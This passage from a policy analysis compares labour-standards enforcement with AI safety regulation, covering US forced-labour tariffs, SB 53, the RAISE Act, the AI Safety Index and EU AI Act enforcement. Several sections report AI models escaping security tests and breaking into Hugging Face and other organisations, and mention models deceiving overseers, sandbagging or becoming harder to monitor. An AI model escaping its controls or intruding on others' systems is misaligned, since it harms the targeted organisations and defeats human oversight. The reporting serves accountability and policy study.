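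The 2.5-point gap is a weak incentive. Suppose a country sells the United States $2 billion a year of goods that the tariffs cover. The tariffs come to $250 million without a ban and $200 million with one, so the ban saves $50 million. If a ban removed the tariffs altogether, it would save the full $250 million. In the inequality, *L* is only the part of the penalty that compliance would avoid, which here is a fifth of the total. The government must weigh this saving against the expense of tracing imports, the loss of cheap inputs and the risk of offending China.

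A country does not get a lower tariff for enforcing its ban. USTR found that Canada, Mexico, the EU and Pakistan had bans but did not enforce them effectively, and it charges them 10%, the same rate as Jordan, which has only promised a ban. A country without a ban can even face a lower total tariff than a country with one. For Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, the 12.5% includes the normal tariff, while most other countries pay the new rate on top of it. On a product with a normal tariff of 10%, the total is 12.5% for Japan, which has no ban, and 20% for India, which has one.

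Thirteen partners have more at stake because USTR also exempted some of their products from the entire tariff, to encourage them to keep their commitments or adopt bans.

Governments have moved quickly. By Castro's count, 25 governments and the EU had bans in place or on the way by 5 August. Many acted before June, when they could not know that the gap would be only 2.5 points, and some wanted a broader trade deal with the United States. They may therefore have acted more from a general fear of US tariffs than because of the gap itself. Few of the new bans have been in force long enough to show whether customs officers will stop any goods.

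### A labour measure or a replacement tariff?

Greer argued that "decades of moral suasion" had failed to remove forced labour from supply chains, and that other countries should do what the United States had done for nearly a century. USTR points out that ten trading partners have committed in trade agreements to adopt bans. It also argues that forced labour gives foreign producers an unfair advantage over American ones.

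Gresser disputes that last point with a case from Georgia, where a labour contractor held migrant farm workers by taking their passports and threatening them. The scheme made about $200 million in profit, but the farms' onions and blueberries seem to have sold at normal prices, because the contractor kept the gains. The case shows that USTR needed evidence of lower prices, and Gresser finds none in USTR's report. One case cannot show how often forced labour leaves prices unchanged.

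Critics mainly argue that the forced-labour tariffs exist to replace earlier ones. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that using other legal powers would leave tariff revenue "virtually unchanged" in 2026. The administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff, and the forced-labour tariffs replaced it when it expired in July. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that officials themselves described the investigations as a way to rebuild the earlier tariffs.

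The figures support the critics' claim that forced labour was not the real reason for the tariffs. American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* (2026) estimated that the forced-labour tariffs, as proposed in June, would cost Americans $58.3 billion a year. The temporary tariff would have cost nearly the same over a full year, $57.8 billion. Castro, who led USTR's work on forced labour until earlier in 2026 and helped negotiate some of the partners' commitments, agrees with the critics.

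Small businesses sued the day after the announcement. Two of them, a spice importer and a watch importer, argue that USTR never properly established its case against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). The Court of International Trade heard arguments on 30 September, and the businesses repeated the argument in October, as Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* reports. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. An appeals court upheld earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in September 2025, which helps the government, but that case rested on a much more detailed account of what China had done.

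No country seems to have escaped the tariffs by reforming since July. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* still listed the Dominican Republic and Vietnam at 12.5% in November, although CSIS counts both among the countries that have adopted bans. Section 301 sets out no procedure for lowering a rate when a government reforms, according to IELP Blog's *Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026). On 25 November, USTR issued 14 reports in a parallel case about excess manufacturing capacity, according to the IELP Blog. That case could lead to further tariffs, which a country could not remove by passing a forced-labour law.

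### The EU's regulation

The EU adopted its own ban in 2024 and will enforce it from December 2027. It covers imports, exports and goods made inside the EU. Authorities must investigate and show that a product involved forced labour before they can order it off the market. The regulation does not presume that goods from any particular region involved forced labour, but authorities may rely on other available evidence if a company or government refuses to cooperate.

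The EU's rules protect honest producers better than the US ban does, but they will also make it harder to act on goods from Xinjiang, where European investigators are unlikely to get access. If the EU manages to exclude such goods, exporters will have fewer large markets for them.

### The protectionism objection

Developing countries have long suspected that rich countries use labour standards to keep out cheap goods, a practice WTO ministers formally rejected in 1996. The history of Section 307 gives some grounds for this suspicion. Because of an exception in the original law, the ban applied only where American producers could meet the demand and so stood to gain from the ban.

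The 2026 tariffs contain a similar exception for products that the United States cannot make or grow in sufficient quantities or at reasonable prices, so they exempt coffee, paprika and many critical minerals, which CSIS lists among the goods known to involve forced labour. But they apply to clothing from many countries, whether or not it was made with forced labour. US textile groups have asked for credits against the tariffs for companies that buy American textiles or clothing from nearby trade partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Textile Groups Urge Regional Sourcing Credit to Offset Forced Labor Tariffs*. The groups would gain business from these credits, which they say would reward well-documented supply chains.

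The United States has been less strict about forced labour at home. Federal prosecutors brought only ten forced-labour cases in 2024, according to the Human Trafficking Legal Center's *Civil Society Statement on the Proposed Section 301 Determinations on Forced Labor* (2026).

The objection is much weaker against the glove orders. The United States made very few rubber gloves, and it blocked imports from the largest foreign producer during a pandemic, when hospitals were short of gloves. CBP also let the imports resume once the company had repaid its workers.

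A measure with a protectionist motive can still help workers. American unions and manufacturers have often supported labour enforcement partly out of self-interest, and the bans that governments adopted to please Washington could help workers if customs officers use them well. The groups behind the civil society statement support such bans, but want governments to have time to set them up and a clear route to a zero tariff. Goods from an Indian factory that treats its workers well currently face the same 10% tariff as goods from one that holds its workers' passports.

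## Safety reporting by AI developers

Most AI safety rules so far require developers to report on what they do, but do not make their right to sell a model depend on what they report. Some of these rules are promises that companies made to governments, and others are state laws that let an attorney general sue a developer that fails to report.

### Who reports, and to whom

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing their models by trying to make them misbehave, protecting model weights and publishing what the models could and could not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

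At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed that each would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it evaluates and manages severe risks. Reporting is more standardised under the Hiroshima Process, begun by the G7 group of rich democracies. Since February 2025 developers have been able to fill in its questionnaire on seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

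California was the first state to require reporting by frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and its final version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

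| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | After a bad report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies | The public | Criticism | Never withdrawn, never monitored |
| Seoul, 2024 | Companies that signed | The public | Criticism | Voluntary; some frameworks still missing in June 2026 |
| Hiroshima, 2025 | Companies that volunteer | The OECD, which publishes | Criticism | Voluntary; three of nine leading developers had reported by June 2026 |
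| SB 53 | Frontier developers | The public and California's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE | Frontier developers | The public and New York's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### One report under SB 53

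Before such a developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must have published a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must update this framework every year, according to ZwillGen (2025). When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report on its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

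Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the same California office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. New York will allow developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Anyone can read the published documents and ask the company about them, but the company does not have to answer. SB 53 does not create a body like the ILO's Committee of Experts to question developers and comment publicly on their reports. From 2027, the emergency office will publish yearly summaries of incidents without naming companies. New York may come closer to the ILO's model, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and will receive developers' disclosures. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026)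 describes the department's authority as broad. California could still strengthen its system through how it applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. According to the law firm Steptoe, violations include failing to publish a framework and failing to report a serious incident. A developer can also break the law by making misleading statements about its compliance.

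In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, *L* is therefore $1 million for a single violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that on an average day. If a report costs $200,000 to write and publish, the fine makes publishing worthwhile as long as *p* × *q*, the chance of detection and punishment, is above 20%. A missing report is easy to notice, so *p* is high. But if safer conduct means delaying a release at a cost of $10 million, the fine for one violation is too small even if punishment is certain. SB 53's penalties can get documents published, but to change what developers do, the law relies mainly on how other people use those documents.

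### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the greater threat to SB 53 and RAISE has come from Congress.

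In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

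By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger bills, none of which would override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the June draft, sponsors one of the bills. Congress has passed none of the three, so SB 53 remains in force and RAISE is due to start on time.

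The White House is also building its own system for reporting AI incidents. Its Super Intelligence Force, which first met in October 2026, told the official Emil Michael to set it up, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not.

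The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. That commitment had three indicators, so the average implies a total of about 8 points out of a possible 48, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

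A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security measures secret. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights also did little model development of their own. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They might have tested their models and published the results without any promise to the White House, so their scores may not reflect the effect of the commitments. Flanagan made the same objection about states that ratify ILO conventions they already follow.

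### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3, where 2 is a C and 4 is an A. The institute itself scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10.

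| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | B− | D+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | C+ | D+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | C | D | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D− | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | D− | F | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | F | 1.0 |
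| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F | F | 0.5 |

All nine developers received higher grades for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of highly advanced AI. The grades are not on a common scale, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if disclosure is easier than safer conduct.

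Since the previous edition in December 2025, four developers' overall grades had fallen, one had risen and three had not changed. Mistral was newly included. Some of the decline may come from the index itself, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

Another problem with the index, as with the ILO's early reports, is that much of the evidence comes from the parties under review. The institute cannot check the companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are true. Its grades for information sharing depend partly on whether companies answer its own survey and endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence, though a careful developer might reasonably refuse to endorse that call. The survey does seem to have produced new disclosures. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public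 Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what the developers report.

### Missing reports and weaker promises

Before SB 53, developers could decide for themselves which models needed a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SB 53 leaves less room for such explanations because it defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it and requires the transparency report by the day of release.

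Mistral and Z.ai, two of the developers in the AI Safety Index, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework two years later. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries but had not filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire.

The developers that published frameworks have since weakened some of their promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. In February 2026 it replaced such binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. According to the index's reviewers, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped its pause commitments, and Meta has also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this happened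 before governments had a lasting alternative in place.

AI companies argue, much as wool manufacturers did in 1831, that a company which restrains itself alone loses business to those that do not. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could prove that they had.

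This may be a sincere description of the incentives, and a pause by a single company might achieve little. It also means the original promises lasted only until they looked likely to become expensive. Publishing the promises did not prevent the retreat from them, but it let outsiders compare the old text with the new.

SB 53 may encourage vaguer promises. It holds large developers to the frameworks they write, so a company that commits to a precise limit takes on more legal risk than one that promises to use its judgement. The index's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contained quantitative thresholds, but this was true before the law took effect.

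### A complaint about a published framework

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how outsiders can use these documents. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, although the model had reached the high-risk threshold. If so, the company might have broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). The company accepted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said its safety report for the model had made the intended meaning clear.

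The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model's cybersecurity risk. But the group could not demand the test results or ask a neutral body to decide what the framework meant, whereas a union can ask the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association to judge a complaint. In California, only the attorney general can decide whether to pursue such an allegation.

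### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called that a mistake.

The law's definitions help explain the gap. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any case where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fit none of these descriptions. A reporting system ought to collect such warnings anyway, because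 the next incident could be much worse.

State officials turned instead to older consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On 4 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, demanded an explanation from OpenAI. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned that the company might have violated those laws. Bird said OpenAI had played down the breach and been vague in public, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office.

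OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in late August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The incident and the criticism that followed most likely prompted the change. A company that now expects to spend more on safety also has a commercial reason to want the same rules for its rivals.

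### What reporting duties have changed

The new laws have most clearly affected companies' internal procedures. Anthropic has written a compliance framework that refers to SB 53 and European rules. Under it, staff identify possible incidents and notify an incident commander, who assembles a team of specialists. The company then reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. That wording is almost identical to SB 53's, so the law very probably prompted the channel. The institute also found that five developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

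The changes do not reach every company equally. The index, which covers evidence up to five months after SB 53 took effect, recorded that OpenAI still had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The law requires such reports regardless, but a company without a policy is more likely to miss the 15-day deadline.

These are useful changes, and a company that has prepared for an incident should respond to it faster. But there is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a release, running a test it would otherwise have skipped or strengthening a model's safeguards because it had to report. Such cases may exist without being documented, since a company that fixes a problem before publishing its report has little reason to announce the problem. Direct government requests have had more visible effects. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026)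 reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it.

### Who could do what unions do?

Ma found that union complaints to the ILO were associated with small improvements in practice, while ratification was not. Unions can make these complaints because they know what happens in a workplace, have a reason to speak up and can act in their own name, which protects individual workers. In AI, different groups have some of these advantages, but none has all three.

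Employees know the most, and SB 53 protects those who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. But the protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem in other work may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

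Company policies have similar gaps. The institute scored them on 29 points drawn partly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta scored well on banning retaliation. None of the nine developers showed that it keeps checking for retaliation until a year after an investigation, or that it measures how well its system works.

In 2024 a dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which barred departing staff from criticising the company, led AI employees to call publicly for a "right to warn". Anthropic renounced such clauses that July. Meta has enforced one against a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case could discourage people from complaining about AI safety, although it did not concern safety itself.

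The institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing case at Anthropic or OpenAI between mid-2025 and June 2026. Employees may have had nothing serious to report, or they may have reported concerns in confidence or been afraid to report them. From 2027, California's attorney general will publish anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should help show which explanation is right. Some insiders have gone to the press. The letter from the attorneys general to OpenAI quotes an account based on four people familiar with the company's model training. They said OpenAI ran so many fast tests at once that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

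**Outside evaluators** can have the technical skill to challenge a company's results, but they usually need its permission to test a model. The index's reviewers found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A hired auditor can still be useful if someone else judges the results. Top Glove chose and paid the consultancy that checked its factories for forced labour, but US customs officials decided whether the evidence was good enough to lift the ban.

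Government AI security institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, do not depend on developers for funding and can examine information too dangerous to publish. They are better suited to the role of labour inspectors than that of unions. Like other government bodies, they may hold back criticism of a company that their government sees as a national asset.

**Rivals** understand the technology and gain if a competitor has to follow the rules. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Private warnings may prevent accidents, but they do not hold anyone to account. A company also has reason not to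 publicly accuse a rival of practices it may follow itself.

The closest equivalent to a union would be an independent organisation that employees could approach in confidence and that could file complaints in its own name. The Midas Project already files such complaints, using public documents. For this to work, a government would need to legally protect employees who speak to such an organisation and appoint a body that must examine its complaints.

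### The case for reporting first

Supporters of reporting argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good safety standards. If a government cannot say how much testing is enough, a penalty for testing too little will be either arbitrary or easy to avoid. SB 53 grew out of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025, which recommended basing policy on evidence and making AI systems more transparent, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

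The existing scores support this argument. Wang and colleagues had to write their own indicators because the White House commitments included no criteria for judging whether they had been kept. The institute could score whistleblowing policies in detail because international standards already existed. Labour standards were also well developed before Cambodia's quota bonus depended on them, so the ILO's monitors could base their checklist on a labour code and on conventions that governments had debated for decades. No comparable checklist exists for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

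Reports can help to build a safety standard. If ten developers describe how they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators can compare the methods, repeat some of the tests and find out which tests predict real danger. Officials who read the reports learn what to ask for next time. Later, a government could base penalties on the tests that worked, with less risk of punishing a careful company for using an unfamiliar method.

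Safety reporting works only if the reports are comparable and somebody with enough expertise reads them. Developers currently choose most of their own measures, and SB 53 keeps some of the most useful information confidential. Officials may learn very little from ten reports that each define "high risk" differently. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would satisfy it and require companies to publish that evidence. The state laws could include all of this without larger fines.

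The stronger objection is that learning takes time. The ILO has refined its supervision over a century, while the US government judged several models released in 2026 to be risky enough to restrict. A government could impose large penalties now on developers that hide incidents, lie about tests or fail to report, because doing so does not require a complete theory of AI safety. It could wait for better evidence before punishing weak safeguards.

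## Safety conditions on selling AI in a market

A developer that breaks a US state reporting law can be fined, but it does not risk losing the right to sell its model. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on any general-purpose model sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, act to take a model off the market.

### Duties that come with selling in the EU

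General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks. Anyone who sells one in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the models' risks to the EU. They must also protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

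A developer does not need a licence to start selling. The Commission has to find a fault afterwards, like a government enforcing a labour clause once the trade agreement has taken effect. Developers' duties and the Commission's powers apply in stages.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling AI-generated content |
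| August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (postponed from August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (postponed from August 2027) |

The postponements described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) affect uses of AI but not the duties on frontier developers.

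The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk. *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, much as Mexico and the United States close labour cases with a remediation plan.

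Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. That is more protection than a Mexican factory gets before the United States suspends settlement of its customs accounts.

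### Who signed the code of practice

The Act does not define how much testing is enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, but one that does not sign must prove compliance another way. MLex reports that signatories expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act does require the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

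The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. According to the European Commission, Meta later signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to EU codes in general.

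It is hard to find a safety practice that a company changed because it signed the code, partly because the code overlaps with what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford, compared the safety measures in a late draft with the published policies of more than a dozen companies and collected existing practices relevant to those measures. Signing could still be useful if it stopped companies from dropping those practices later, but Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, after it had signed.

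*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes a year of technical talks meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, but gives no examples of improvement. The best outside evidence of improvement is the fuller safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute recorded, though approaching American deadlines may also have prompted these.

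### The powers used by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before then as very cooperative.

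The hardest case so far concerns OpenAI, over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic, which disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

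Bloomberg's sources said that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had not announced any fine or ordered any model off the market.

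Any case against the two companies may depend on a research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on sale, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The outcome could depend largely on whether the models that escaped, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale. If the exemption covers the escaped models, the EU will have a gap similar to the one in California's SB 53.

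Detection is another weak point. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

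The AI Office has better channels for third-party complaints than California. It has opened one for the public, one for companies that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with developers. The companies that build on a model come closest to a union's position, because they know the product well and can complain in their own name. However, their business depends on the developer, and they see how the model behaves in use but not the developer's tests.

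### A 3% fine compared with the EU market

A hypothetical developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, of which $8 billion comes from the EU. The largest possible fine is 3% of total revenue, or $1.2 billion. If half of the EU revenue remains after the cost of serving European customers, a year's exclusion from the EU costs the developer $4 billion in profit.

Suppose that proper safety testing would delay the developer's next model and cost it $600 million, which is *c* in the inequality. If the maximum fine is the only threat, the developer is better off testing when *p* × *q* is above 50%. If the threat is a year's exclusion, it is better off testing when *p* × *q* is above 15%.

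This makes exclusion look far more effective, but the Commission is much less likely to use it. The developer's customers, including European companies that rely on the model, would lose access to it, and the developer's home government might retaliate. Suppose that *p* is 50% whatever the penalty, and that after detection the chance of a maximum fine is 40% and the chance of a year's exclusion is 5%.

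| Penalty | *p* | *q* | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 50% | 40% | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| A year's exclusion | 50% | 5% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Three months' restriction | 50% | 30% | $1 billion | $150 million |

On these numbers, the fine deters more than exclusion, which would need to be at least 30% as likely as the fine to match it. Even if the developer faced both penalties, its expected loss would be $340 million, less than the $600 million cost of testing. A three-month restriction, which the Commission might be more willing to impose, deters more than the threat of a full year's exclusion. The United States had the same advantage with Cambodia because it could refuse a few percentage points of extra quota instead of closing its market.

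Another weakness in the Act's text is that a developer that ignores a request to withdraw its model faces a fine under the same 3% cap. The invented developer could pay $1.2 billion and keep $4 billion a year in profit, unless the Commission fined it again or the courts stepped in. In practice, a large company would probably not defy the Commission so openly, because European businesses and public bodies would hesitate to buy from it.

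For small developers, the fine can be the more serious threat, because the €15 million alternative exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with revenue below €500 million.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Governments have already cut off access to AI products, though over data protection rather than safety. At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, had not told people how it used their data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day or soon after. The Garante then published conditions for lifting its order.

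ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks later. By then, OpenAI had published more information about its use of personal data, given people in Europe a form to object to training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also let people ask it to delete inaccurate information about them, but said it could not yet correct such information in the model's answers.

Italy alone was a small market for OpenAI, but the order put more pressure on the company because the same EU law applied in every member state and other countries' regulators had begun to look at ChatGPT. The conditions were specific and cheap to meet, so *c* was low. OpenAI had already made these changes when the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, a fine it challenged in court.

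DeepSeek responded differently. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

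DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy, where its chatbot was free. It had published its model's weights, so Italians could still run the model on their own computers or through another company's service. A market-access condition is weak against a developer that earns nothing in the market and whose product anyone can copy. A separate Italian consumer-protection case later ended with DeepSeek agreeing to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false.

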